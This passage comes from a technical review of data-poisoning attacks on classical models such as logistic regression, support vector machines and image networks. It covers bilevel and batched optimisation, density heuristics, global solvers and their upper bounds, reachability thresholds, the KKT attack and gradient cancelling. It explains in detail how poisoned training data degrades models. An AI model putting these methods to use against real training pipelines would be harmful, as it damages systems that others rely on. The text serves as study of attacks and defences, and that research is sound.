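A compromise is to optimise in batches. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, attack models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. On their loan dataset, with 3,361 training samples, they optimise 252 poisoned samples together, fix them, and move on to the next batch, replacing up to 45% of the training set. Batching also saves computation, because one simulated training run supplies the gradients for the whole batch. However, the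 attacker optimises the early batches for a smaller attack than the final one and never revises them.

### Limits on the features

The range of allowed features changes both the best attack and which searches can find it. In the one-point example with no limit on x, a search that starts above 1 keeps increasing x forever. The clean loss approaches 1, although a value of x below 1 would give 1.46. If x has to lie between 0 and 3, the highest possible clean loss is 0.36.

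If x has to lie between 0 and 1, like a pixel value, the best possible loss with label 1 is 0.043, at x = 0.41. A search that stops there has succeeded, even though the earlier failed search stopped at the same point with the same loss. An observer who sees only the final loss therefore cannot tell whether the search was bad or the attacker was tightly restricted. The label also matters, because a point at x = 1 with label −1 satisfies the same limit and gives a loss of 1.

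Limits of this kind confine a real image with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, to a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. When damage grows towards the edges of the box, as it did in the linear toy problem of Biggio and his co-authors, the search may end in a corner because it can go no further. A different starting point may lead to a different corner.

Trying to avoid detection also changes the function that the attacker must optimise. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues subtract a penalty for conspicuous points from the damage, and set the balance with a weight that is 1 when only damage counts. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the poisoned points were far outliers at a weight of 1 but lay among the clean data at 0.6, because the penalty's gradient was much larger than the damage's and dominated the search. After the researchers rescaled the two terms to similar sizes, the points moved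 inwards gradually as the weight fell. An attack can therefore look weak because its two competing aims are measured on different scales.

### Can a simple rule do as well?

If gradient search often stops at mediocre local maxima, a good heuristic might match it with much less computation. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) tested this on linear classifiers. The hammer in the title is bilevel optimisation, and the nut is the linear classifier.

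Their rule puts poisoned samples where one class is densest and gives them the label of the other class. The attacker picks a few random images of the first class, called prototypes, and searches for a weighted combination of them that maximises an estimate of that class's density. This search also follows a gradient, but only that of the density estimate, so the attacker never trains a model and does not need the victim's training data. Optimising weights instead of pixel values also reduces the number of variables. Fifteen weights were enough for digit images with 784 pixels, and 30 for colour photographs with 3,072 values.

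Cinà and his co-authors compared the rule with the 2012 attack on support vector machines and a similar bilevel attack on logistic regression. The victim models were trained to tell two classes apart, such as 4s from 0s or frogs from ships. The rule did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim's training only lightly penalised large weights. It was also much faster. With 100 poisoned digits and 400 clean ones, it took about 11 seconds, while the bilevel attacks took between 2 and 8 minutes. On the photographs, the bilevel attack on logistic regression took over four and a half hours with one setting of the victim's penalty, while the rule took less than ten seconds.

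Surprisingly, in a two-dimensional illustration, the rule placed the points well away from the region where the bilevel objective was highest. So the rule finds a different solution, rather than the same one with less computation. Similarly, in the one-point example, the flipped copy at x = 1 needs no optimisation and gives 69% of the maximum loss, which is higher than two of the three hills.

Cinà and colleagues describe the bilevel attacks as solving the problem exactly, but gradient ascent does not guarantee an exact solution. Where the rule did more damage, the bilevel attack had missed more damaging images that were available to it, because the rule's images obey the same limits on pixel values. The search may have stopped at a low local maximum of the loss, or it may have reached a high loss that did not translate into many errors. The comparison reports accuracy, which doesn't distinguish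 between these explanations. The results are good evidence against those particular attacks but weaker evidence against the bilevel formulation.

The result also may not carry over to neural networks, which Cinà and his co-authors left for future work. In experiments by Liao and his co-authors, optimised poison did far more damage to neural networks than label flipping did. Label flipping is cruder than the density rule, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that optimisation can sometimes be worth the effort.

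### What the theorems guarantee

A typical convergence theorem for gradient ascent guarantees only that the search approaches a stationary point, provided the objective is smooth and the steps are small enough. In the one-point example, 0, 0.41, 1 and −2.41 are all stationary points. The limit of the allowed range, x = 3, also counts in a constrained problem, because the gradient there points out of the range. A search that ends at any of these five points satisfies the guarantee, although the clean loss across them ranges from 0 to 1.46. Solla and Royset prove this kind of guarantee for their bilevel method.

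A small random nudge would free a search stuck at 0 or 1, where the damage rises on both sides, but not one stuck at 0.41. Proving that the search converges to the best attack requires a further assumption about the shape of the outer problem, and the example shows that convex training does not guarantee that assumption.

Some authors go further and claim that finding the best attack is computationally intractable. Carnerero-Cano and his co-authors state that solving their attack problem is "strongly NP-Hard", meaning NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. They don't prove this for poisoning, but cite Jonathan Bard's *Practical Bilevel Optimization*, a general book on bilevel problems. In 2015, Mei and Zhu had also relied on the hardness of bilevel problems in general.

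Bilevel problems are hard as a class, but some are easy, such as the one-point example, which a quadratic equation solves. To prove that poisoning is hard, one would have to show that an attacker's problem, with its particular loss function and limits on the data, can encode a problem already known to be hard. Even that proof would cover only the worst cases, and a typical spam filter might be easier to attack. The cited result is therefore a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not explain why a given attack failed.

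### Looking for the best possible attack

Global optimisation searches for the best attack and a proof that nothing better exists. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tried this on logistic regression, a convenient victim because its training problem is convex and a penalty on large coefficients makes the solution unique. The attacker adds samples with fixed labels and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on the clean training data.

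As in implicit differentiation, the condition that the training gradient is zero replaces training. This condition is still hard to work with because it contains a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), for every sample and multiplies unknown features by unknown coefficients.

Costa and colleagues remove the sigmoids by giving each sample a new variable a, between 0 and 1, to stand for the sigmoid's value. Let θ be the sample's score, with a sign that makes larger values worse, so that its loss is φ(θ) = log(1 + e^θ). Convex analysis then gives the inequality

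φ(θ) + φ*(a) − aθ ≥ 0, where φ*(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a).

The left side is zero only when a equals the sigmoid of θ. A new constraint requires the sum of these left sides over all samples to be at most zero. None of them can be negative, so all must be zero, and every a must equal the sigmoid of its θ. Because of the zero-gradient condition, a term in the squared size of the coefficients can replace the sum of the products aθ, which makes the constraint convex.

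The reformulation then replaces each poisoned sample's features x with h = ax, which makes the zero-gradient condition linear. The attacker's objective becomes concave, shaped like a single hill. The only non-convex parts left are the equations aθ = ±β·h, one for each poisoned sample, which multiply unknowns together. Here β is the list of coefficients. The reformulation is exact, so every attack in the original problem corresponds to one in the new problem with the same clean loss.

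A global solver handles the remaining products by branch and bound. It divides the ranges of the variables into boxes, calculates an upper limit on the damage that attacks in each box can do, and discards any box whose limit is below the damage of the best attack found so far. When the highest remaining limit equals the damage of the best attack, the solver has proved that attack optimal.

Before trying this, Costa and her co-authors measured how well ordinary local search worked. They used eight datasets, trained on 30% of each, and set ε at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The poisoned labels alternated between the two classes. For each of five random splits of the data, they ran a local solver from five random starting positions and kept the attack with the highest clean loss. The table gives the average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points.

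| Dataset | Samples | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 15% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 683 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Smarket (stock index direction) | 1,250 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 214 | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| College (type of university) | 777 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| OJ (choice of juice brand) | 1,070 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
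| Banknote (counterfeits) | 1,372 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 351 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Spambase (spam) | 4,601 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 |

Local search seriously damaged most of these models. On Banknote, the drop in accuracy, as a fraction, grew from 0.132 to 0.287. The search was also fast, with all five starts together taking under a second on average, except on Spambase, where they took between 8 and 68 seconds. Because the researchers kept only the best of the five, we can't tell from the results how often a single start got stuck.

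In the Spambase row, the search kept making progress on the attacker's objective as poison was added, although test accuracy was down by about 0.26 whatever the amount. The objective, the total loss on the 1,380 clean training emails, rose from about 908 at ε = 5% to 998 at ε = 20%, so the average loss rose from 0.66 to 0.72. A model that gave every email a 50% chance of being spam would have an average loss of 0.69. From ε = 10%, the correlation between the model's predictions and the true labels was close to zero. The extra poison still increased the loss, for example by making some wrong predictions more confident, but it hardly changed the number of wrong answers.

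Costa and her co-authors had less success proving attacks optimal. They compared the direct and the new formulation, each with two sets of limits on the variables, on one split of every dataset at all four values of ε. They gave a solver called SCIP one hour for each of the 128 runs, and none certified an optimum. They report that earlier work by Guedes-Ayala and others on ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients, solved only toy examples to global optimality.

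The runs did produce upper limits on the damage. The gap between the best attack found and the upper limit, as a percentage of the best attack's loss, ranged from 4.2% to 78.3% with the new formulation and reached 227% with the direct one. The direct formulation's upper limits never improved on one that needs no solver. That limit follows because the victim could always set every coefficient to zero, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per sample. Training can do no worse than this, and the clean loss is part of the training loss, so the clean loss can't exceed 0.69 times the total number of clean and poisoned samples.

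The new formulation improved the upper limits but not the attacks. It found a valid attack in 26 or 24 of the 32 cases, depending on the limits on the variables, and some of these attacks had losses up to 6% below the best known. The direct formulation with the tighter variable limits found a valid attack in all 32.

### How to read a wide gap

A gap of 78% means that the best possible attack might cause up to 78% more loss than the best one found. Such an attack may not exist, since the gap could come from a weak attack, an upper limit that is too high, or both.

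The one-point example shows that a large gap between an attack's loss and the upper limit doesn't mean a better attack exists. If the victim set w to 0, the total squared error would be 2, so the clean loss can never exceed 2. The best attack produces a clean loss of 1.46, and the limit is 37% higher. If x has to lie between 0 and 1, the best attack produces a clean loss of 0.043, and the same limit is more than 4,500% higher.

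The upper limits in the experiments were probably loose. To calculate a limit for a box, the solver replaces each product of unknowns with a range of values that is easier to handle. On Biopsy, a could range from 0 to 1 and θ from about −28 to 28. When a = 0.5 and θ = 0, their product is 0, but across a box this wide the solver's approximation allows any value from −14 to 14. The solver has to split the ranges many times to remove this slack, and each poisoned sample adds more products. Extra calculations narrowed the ranges for the clean data considerably but left those for the poisoned samples almost unchanged.

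The attacks show some signs of being good. On Biopsy at ε = 20%, all four combinations of formulation and variable limits reached a clean loss of 78.77 or 78.78, while the upper limit was 134.1. This agreement makes it less likely that the search stopped at a poor local maximum, though all four runs may share a weakness in how they search. The result also covers only attacks with the prescribed labels, and an attacker who could choose the labels might do better.

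A narrow gap between the best attack found and the upper limit is much more informative than a wide one. On Smarket at ε = 5%, the best attack found had a loss of 262 and the upper limit was 273, so no search could have raised the loss by more than 4.2% with the same labels and constraints. The model's test accuracy was 51.2% before the attack, which is close to guessing, so there was little left to damage.

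## When can no poison set reach the attacker's target?

Costa and colleagues' upper limits cover every possible attack at once, which is partly why they take so much computation. A much easier question is whether any poison set of the allowed size would make training produce one particular set of parameters w.

Lu and colleagues answered this question in 2023, and they had reason to suspect that often no poison set can reach the target. Their earlier attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by only 1.11 percentage points, even though it moved the network's parameters by 74% of their original size. Editing the parameters directly, without poisoned data, lowered the same network's accuracy by 24.78 points and moved them by only 50%. The attack had therefore failed to reach much worse parameters that were closer to the clean model.

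### Cancelling the clean gradient

Training can settle at w only if the gradient of the training loss is zero there. Let g now stand for the average gradient of the clean samples at w, and q for the average gradient of the poisoned samples at w. The training loss is a weighted average of the clean and the poisoned loss, so the condition is

(1 − λ)g + λq = 0, or, after dividing by 1 − λ, g + εq = 0.

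Lu and colleagues call w reachable at a given poisoning ratio if some allowed poison set satisfies this equation. The attacker can check this without simulating training. Since w is fixed, the attacker can compute g in one pass over the clean data, then check whether poisoned samples can have the average gradient q = −g/ε. At ε = 3%, q has to be about 33 times as long as g and point in the opposite direction.

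If a given share of poison is enough to reach w, any larger share is also enough. Suppose 3% is enough and the attacker may now supply 10% of the training set. They can keep the original poison at 3% of the total and fill the other 7% with copies of clean samples. The training set then has the same composition as before, so the gradient at w is still zero. This works only if the attacker may submit clean samples as poison, as Lu and colleagues assume.

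At a share of 100% the attacker supplies the whole training set. If the gradients cannot cancel even then, no amount of poison will produce w. This case resembles an older problem in machine teaching, in which a teacher constructs the entire training set. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) gives the number of samples such a teacher needs to teach a chosen model to ridge regression, a support vector machine or logistic regression. A poisoner has a harder job because the clean data pull the parameters away from w.

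### Why a regression line can go anywhere

In least-squares regression, the loss on a sample is (wᵀx − y)²/2, and its gradient is (wᵀx − y)x, the prediction error times the features. If nothing limits the features or the label, the attacker can produce any q by repeating a single sample. For example, x = g and y = wᵀg + 1/ε give an error of −1/ε and a gradient of −g/ε, as required. The attacker can therefore reach any w with any positive poisoning ratio. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because it only adds a fixed vector to the gradient that the poison must cancel.

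For example, take 100 clean copies of the point (1, 1), which a line through the origin fits with a slope of 1, and suppose the attacker wants a slope of −1. Adding one poisoned point at (1, −201) achieves this, and so does adding one at (10, −30), which has a less extreme label but a more extreme feature. Lu and colleagues tried the same thing on two-dimensional random data. Their attack produced the target line at every poisoning ratio they tested, and the poisoned points lay farther from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

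Statisticians have long known that one bad sample can make least-squares parameters arbitrarily large, so they say the method has a breakdown point of zero. The reachability result shows that the attacker can also choose the parameters' exact values.

These results assume that the attacker can choose any feature value and any label. If the attacker must leave the poisoned label at 1, a point at x satisfies the condition for a slope of −1 only when ε = −2/(x(x + 1)). The smallest positive value of this is 8, at x = −0.5, so the attacker needs at least eight poisoned points for every clean one. Before, one per hundred was enough.

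### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression behaves differently even when the features are unlimited. The signed sample z is a sample's features multiplied by its label, which is 1 or −1. The score t = wᵀz is positive when the model classifies the sample correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient is −z/(1 + e^t).

Yu (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, a set of lecture slides by one of the theory's authors, derives the limit in one step. Take the inner product of the reachability condition with w, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

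⟨w, g⟩ + ε⟨w, q⟩ = 0.

A poisoned sample with score t contributes −t/(1 + e^t) to ⟨w, q⟩. The lowest value this expression can take is −0.2785, at t = 1.2785. No poison set can therefore make ⟨w, q⟩ lower than −0.2785, and w is reachable only if

ε ≥ τ = max(⟨w, g⟩/0.2785, 0).

The inner product ⟨w, g⟩ measures how the clean loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. It is positive when w is confidently wrong about much of the clean data, and the clean samples then pull the weights towards zero. The poison has to pull them outwards, and only samples that w classifies correctly do that. A sample pulls weakly if w gets it barely right, because its score is small, or if w gets it right with great confidence, because its loss is nearly flat. The pull is strongest at a score of 1.28, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 78%.

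There is no such limit on pulling the weights towards zero, since a misclassified outlier pulls harder the farther out it lies. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The breakdown behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the logistic regression model*, proved that adding severe outliers drives the parameters of logistic regression to zero, and never to infinity.

The threshold is exact if the attacker can choose the features freely. They can place all the poison at z = αg, for some number α, so that its gradient lies along g and every component cancels at the same time. The right α has to satisfy

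εα/(1 + e^(α⟨w, g⟩)) = 1,

and when ⟨w, g⟩ is positive this has a solution exactly when ε ≥ τ. One repeated sample is then enough. When ⟨w, g⟩ is zero or negative, τ is 0 and any positive ratio will do. Lu and colleagues call this sudden change at τ a phase transition. Suya and colleagues also give a lower bound on the poison needed for a chosen target, but it may be hard to compute even for logistic regression.

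Other losses only change the constant. It is 1 for the hinge loss and about 0.37 for the exponential loss, so for the same ⟨w, g⟩ both have lower thresholds than logistic regression. Lu and colleagues also describe a loss that is zero for every correctly classified sample, however small the margin, which makes the constant zero. A correctly classified sample then contributes no gradient, and no poison set of any size can reach parameters that misclassify a clean sample. The drawback of using this loss as a defence is that setting all the weights to zero also gives a loss of zero, so the victim's model may learn nothing.

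### A worked example with one weight

Suppose every signed clean sample equals 1 and the model has a single weight w. The model classifies every clean sample correctly if w is positive and misclassifies every one if w is negative. The clean gradient is g = −1/(1 + e^w), so ⟨w, g⟩ = −w/(1 + e^w). The table gives the poison required to reach three bad targets, first with no limit on the features and then with signed features between −1 and 1.

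| Target w | Clean accuracy at w | Threshold τ | Where the poison goes | ε needed with features in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 2.63 | −1.28 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0% | 0.19 | −12.8 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0% | 0.018 | −128 | 1.01 |

With 1,000 clean samples, the attacker needs 2,626 poisoned ones to reach w = −1 but only 189 to reach w = −0.1. The two models make the same mistakes and differ only in confidence. The model with w = −1 gives its wrong answers a probability of 73%, compared with 52% for the model with w = −0.1.

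The attacker loses this advantage once the features have to stay within [−1, 1]. Distant points are no longer available, and the best remaining position is −1, where each poisoned sample is a clean sample with the wrong label. To reach any negative w, the attacker then needs more poisoned samples than clean ones. If the limit were 10 instead of 1, the attacker would need a ratio of poisoned to clean samples of just over 10%.

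Under such limits, attacks below the threshold τ still cannot reach w, but τ may be far below the amount of poison the attacker needs. For w = −0.1, it gives 0.19 when the true requirement is 1.11. Real data nearly always have limits of this kind, and enforcing them can make an attack much weaker. In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues let the poisoned pixels leave the range of normal images. At ε = 100%, the attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits by 67.0 points. Clipping the pixels to the range of the clean images reduced this drop to 29.0 points, and for a convolutional network the drop shrank from 23.8 to 13.3 points.

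### An unreachable target can have a reachable neighbour

The threshold applies to a particular set of parameters, but an attacker usually cares about how much damage the attack does. For a linear classifier without an intercept, dividing all the weights by an increasingly large positive number shrinks ⟨w, g⟩ towards zero without changing any predicted labels. If the features are unlimited, the threshold therefore rules out only the more confident versions of the classifier. At any positive poisoning ratio, the attacker can still obtain any labels such a classifier can predict by targeting a version with small enough weights.

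Even a very bad model can have a threshold of zero. In one example, the clean data are ten samples with two signed features. The second feature is always 1, so a model that relies on it makes no mistakes. The first is −0.1 for nine samples and 2 for the tenth. The target w = (1, 0) ignores the useful feature and misclassifies nine samples out of ten, and its threshold is 8.4%. The target (0.1, 0) makes exactly the same mistakes, but its threshold is 0 because the one correctly classified sample pulls the weights outwards more strongly than the other nine pull them inwards. An attacker with a ratio of 1% can reach this target by placing the poison near (−7, −75), where it is easy to spot.

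A target can have a high threshold even if reaching it would do no harm. Lu and colleagues give an example with three samples, at −1, 0 and 1, where the outer two are positive and the middle one is negative. Clean training with an intercept produces a model that gives every input a two-thirds probability of being positive. Doubling the model's parameters raises that probability to four fifths but changes no prediction. The doubled parameters are therefore a harmless target, yet their threshold is about 0.66. Counting samples gives nearly the same value, because adding two positive samples at 0, a ratio of 2/3, makes four of the five samples positive. The small difference arises because an intercept is a constant feature, which the attacker cannot scale.

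Using handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of scaling by halving the parameters of their targets. The table shows the threshold and the accuracy lost at ε = 3%, in percentage points.

| Victim | τ, original target | τ, halved target | Accuracy lost, original target | Accuracy lost, halved target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.54 | 23.0 | 44.1 |
| Fully connected network | 2.48 | 1.41 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
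| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.42 | 9.6 | 12.0 |

An attack can do harm without reaching its target. The attacks at a ratio of 3%, which is far below every threshold in the table, still did real damage. With ε = 100%, the poison for the halved logistic regression target caused a drop of 79.6 points, while the target itself would have caused a drop of only 70.9. The retrained model evidently did not match the target.

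Reachability gives the victim a guarantee only if every sufficiently harmful w can be shown to be out of reach. Lu and colleagues allow for this by defining success over a whole set of targets, but they concede that checking the set may not be computationally feasible. One can also bound the damage directly. *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Virginia, shows that even the best indiscriminate attack achieves little under some theoretical distributions, when the classes are well separated and vary little and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. The last condition matches the one-weight example, where a limit on the features did more to stop the attacker than the threshold did.

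### More classes, and neural networks

With c classes, the model has a column of weights for each class. Let W be the table of all these weights and G the average clean gradient, in the same layout. The condition becomes

ε ≥ τ(c) = max(⟨W, G⟩/k, 0), where k is the solution of ke^k = (c − 1)/e.

The constant k is 0.28 for two classes, as before, 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for 200. It grows because, with many classes, a model's prediction remains uncertain even when the correct class scores well above the others. Poisoned samples can therefore have higher scores and still influence training.

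With more than two classes, this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In the two-class case, placing the poison along g cancelled every component at once. With more classes, the reachability condition is a table of equations, and τ(c) adds only the diagonal entries, so it can be zero when the individual entries are not. Lu and colleagues also show that the attacker may need several distinct poisoned samples, at least as many as the rank of the clean gradient table, which can be up to nine for ten classes.

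In a neural network, the poisoned samples must meet further requirements. The last layer is a linear classifier on the features computed by the earlier layers, so the bound applies to the last layer's weights. But the same samples must also cancel the gradient of every earlier layer, and they must be actual inputs that produce the required features. The formula for τ(c) does not account for either requirement. Even if a poison set satisfies them all, w is only a stationary point, and training from a random start may never reach it. Lu and colleagues mention that the definition could also include requirements on curvature or stability.

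A victim model could in principle still end training at parameters that no poison set can make stationary, because network training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero.

For their experiments with ten and 200 classes, Lu and colleagues report τ(2), the two-class value, because they find it much more indicative of what their attack can achieve. This value is roughly 4 times the bound they proved for ten classes and 11 times the bound for 200. The last column below divides their reported values by these factors.

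| Victim | Classes | Reported τ(2) | Proved bound τ(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 10 | 115% | 29% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10 | 248% | 63% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10 | 98% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 129% | 33% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 200 | 108% | 10% |

ResNets are deep image networks, and TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs. The theory does not determine whether the target is reachable for values between the two columns. The claim that no algorithm can succeed below the threshold applies only to the last column.

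### Testing the threshold

Lu and colleagues tested the theory with gradient cancelling, an algorithm that adjusts the poisoned samples to bring the sum of the clean and poisoned gradients at w as close to zero as possible. Their simplest dataset has 200 points clustered around the four input combinations of the logical OR function. Logistic regression trained on the clean points has 100% accuracy. The researchers chose a grid of targets that all misclassify every point, and computed τ for each. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% when ε was at least τ, but not when ε was smaller. The remaining gradient also dropped clearly as ε rose past τ.

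They found a similar pattern on 1,000 random samples with ten features, and on images of the digits 1 and 7. The match was looser in higher dimensions, which they attributed mainly to harder optimisation. This is plausible because, for two classes and unlimited features, a suitable poison set exists as soon as ε reaches τ, so any gradient that remains when ε is above τ means the search failed to find it.

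In the three-sample example, ε was 52% and the threshold was about 67%, and the gradient never reached zero at any learning rate the researchers tried. When they divided the target by 1.1, its threshold fell to 51%, just below ε, and the gradient went to zero immediately.

The experiments on all ten digits fixed ε at 100% and used increasingly distant targets for logistic regression and two neural networks. When τ(2) was above 100%, the gradient levelled off above zero, and at a higher value for larger τ(2). The same happened with fixed targets and decreasing ε. However, the proved bound excludes a target at ε = 100% only if τ(2) is above about 395%. Below that, the gradient could have levelled off because no poison set reaches the target or because the search got stuck.

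Another of their experiments suggests that this does happen. They used models that their 2022 attack had produced at ε = 100% as new targets. The logistic regression target had τ(2) = 233%, even though a poison set less than half that size had already produced it. So τ(2) is not a true limit for ten classes, unless that training run stopped well short of a zero gradient. The result is consistent with the proved bound of about 59%. At ε = 100%, gradient cancelling then lowered the victim's accuracy by only 5.53 points. The 2022 attack had lowered it by 8.97 points with the same amount of poison, so gradient cancelling had missed a better poison set of that size.

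### Thresholds for single inputs

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, apply the threshold to attacks on one chosen image. They start from a clean model and take a single gradient step towards the false label, just large enough to change the prediction for that image. They then compute τ for the resulting parameters. This does not require running an attack, and it takes about 30 seconds for one image and all nine false labels in CIFAR-10.

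Xu and colleagues compared the results with those of gradient matching, an attack that makes the poisoned samples push the model in the direction that would misclassify the chosen image. The attacker replaced 1% of the training set with slightly perturbed images and kept the original labels. For each of the ten true classes, they compared the false label with the lowest success rate (the difficult label) to the one with the highest (the easy label). The average τ was higher for the difficult label in eight of the ten classes. If either label were equally likely to have the higher average, this would happen in at least eight classes about one time in 18. The exceptions were dogs and horses. For dogs, the average τ was 0.25% for the easy label and 0.10% for the difficult one. Values also varied widely within each group. For images of planes paired with their most difficult label, the average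 was 0.24% with a standard deviation of 0.34%.

Xu and colleagues call τ a lower bound on the poison budget, but it bounds only the budget for the particular parameters that their single step produces. Any parameters that misclassify the image would satisfy the attacker, and some may need less poison. But keeping the labels and barely changing the images makes every target harder to reach than one would expect from τ. The averages they report for τ are all below 0.34%, well within the attacker's 1%, yet attacks on planes with the most difficult label succeeded only 57% of the time.

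## Does aiming at chosen model parameters make the search easier?

Once the attacker has fixed the parameters w that training should produce, they can search for poisoned samples without simulating any training. The attacker computes the average clean gradient g once. They then adjust the poisoned samples, and so their average gradient q, to shrink the remaining gradient, which reachability requires to be zero:

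r = g + εq.

The derivative of half the squared length of r with respect to a poisoned sample is rᵀM, where M is, up to a constant factor, the same table as in implicit differentiation. The attacker doesn't need to invert a Hessian or differentiate through a training run. Lu and colleagues point out that each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

A fixed target can also remove local optima. Take the earlier example of a line through the origin, with one clean point (1, 1) and one poisoned point (x, 1), where x lies between −3 and 3. Gradient ascent on the damage found the best attack, at x = −2.41, only from starting positions below 0. Now suppose the attacker knows that this attack produces a slope of −0.21 and aims for that slope. Apart from a factor of 2, the remaining gradient is

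r = (w − 1) + (wx − 1)x = −0.207(x + 2.41)².

The size of r falls steadily as x approaches −2.41 from either side, so gradient descent on r² reaches −2.41 from every starting position. The poisoned point still does no damage at x = 0 or x = 1, but this no longer stops the search, because the attacker is minimising r² rather than maximising damage. However, the attacker had to solve the original problem to know the target. In practice, they have to guess one.

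### The KKT attack

Koh and colleagues built an attack on linear support vector machines this way. They call it the KKT attack, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend the zero-gradient condition to problems with constraints.

The attack first generates target parameters, called decoy parameters. It selects test samples according to the clean model's loss on them, flips their labels, adds several copies to the clean data, and trains a model on the result. This model tends to have a high test error because it has learned the flipped labels. It also tends to keep a fairly low loss on the clean data, so a small poison set has a better chance of producing its parameters. Varying the number of copies and the selection threshold gave 99 candidates for the Enron spam data. Dropping every candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than some other candidate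 left 48.

The next step is to find poison for each target. Koh and colleagues prove that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, an attacker can replace any larger poison set with many copies of two distinct points, one for each label, without using more poison in total. The theorem requires the allowed features for each label to form a convex set, and the numbers of copies may be fractional. The attacker then has to choose only the positions of the two points and how to split the copies between them.

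Hinge loss makes this last problem easy. A point inside the margin has the gradient −x if its label is positive and x if it is negative, so for a fixed split, r depends linearly on the positions of the two points. The squared length of r is therefore convex in those positions, and a standard solver can find the best ones. Constraints keep both points inside the margin, where these gradients hold. The researchers tried seven splits for each target and kept the attack with the highest test error.

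At ε = 3%, the KKT attack raised the error on Enron to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for gradient ascent with implicit differentiation. The KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while gradient ascent took 286 minutes and also used a graphics processor. On 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 features, where gradient ascent was too slow to run, the KKT attack raised the error from 11.9% to 27.8%. Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the test set, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

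The speed and reliability depend on hinge loss. With logistic loss, a sample's gradient is not linear in its features, and the search can get stuck even though the target is fixed. Suya and colleagues showed this on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Their target model for logistic regression had 67.3% accuracy. With 181 poisoned samples, the KKT attack left the victim at 99.5%, slightly above its clean accuracy of 98.5%. Their own attack, with the same target and number of samples, lowered accuracy to 72.5%, so a much better poison set existed than the one the KKT search found.

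### Gradient cancelling

Lu and colleagues extend the approach to any differentiable loss, including that of a neural network. Their method, gradient cancelling, starts with a random selection of clean samples as the poison set and keeps their labels. The attacker computes r, moves the features of every poisoned sample a small step in the direction that reduces r, and puts the samples back into the allowed range if there is one. Lu and colleagues repeated these steps 1,000 times in their experiments.

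The problem is convex if the attacker can choose any distribution of poison. A distribution assigns a weight to each possible sample, and q is the weighted average of the samples' gradients. Since r is linear in the weights, its squared length is convex in them. An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned samples adjusts their features instead, and a sample's gradient is usually a non-linear function of its features.

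In the example of the line through the origin, a poisoned point at x = −0.5 or x = 3 produces a slope of 0.4. Suppose the attacker aims for this slope but must keep x between −3 and 2. A search that starts at x = 1.5 moves right and stops at x = 2, where r = −1. To reach −0.5, the point would have to pass x = 1.25, where r is −1.23, so r would first move further from 0. An attacker who can divide the point's weight can avoid this. Moving half the weight from 2 to −0.5 changes r from −1 to −0.5, and moving the rest brings it to 0.

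Lu and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this convexity. It repeatedly finds the single sample whose gradient most strongly opposes r, gives it some weight, and scales down the weights of the others. But finding that sample is often a non-convex problem, especially for neural networks, and the attacker would also have to turn the unequal weights into a list of samples. So in their experiments they instead moved a fixed number of equally weighted samples, which gives up the convexity.

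### Adding one sample at a time

Suya and colleagues go back to training the model repeatedly, but they never differentiate through the training. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison added so far, then finds the sample on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most and adds it to the poison set. Training on this sample pushes the victim's model towards the target where the two differ most. The attacker can stop when the largest gap in loss is small enough, or when the poison budget runs out.

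This takes one training run per poisoned sample, which is practical for linear models. Adding two copies of each sample halved the running time on images of the digits 1 and 7, and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%. The attacker also doesn't have to choose the size of the poison set in advance, whereas the KKT attack has to start again for each size.

The method comes with a convergence guarantee. In the 2020 preprint, Suya and colleagues prove that at least one of the models from the first T rounds has a largest loss gap to the target of no more than

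(α(T) + A)/(γT).

A is the amount by which the target scores worse than the clean model on the victim's training objective, summed over the clean samples. The theorem as stated includes only the loss in A, but the proof requires A to include the victim's penalty on large weights too. α(T) grows no faster than the logarithm of T, and γ is a positive constant that depends on the target. The bound therefore goes to zero as the attacker adds more poison. It applies to the best model so far, which may not be the most recent one.

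The proof makes several assumptions:

- The loss is convex, and there is a limit on how fast it can change with the parameters.
- The penalty is strongly convex, as the squared size of the weights is. Without this, the model can change drastically from one round to the next, and the attack may not converge.
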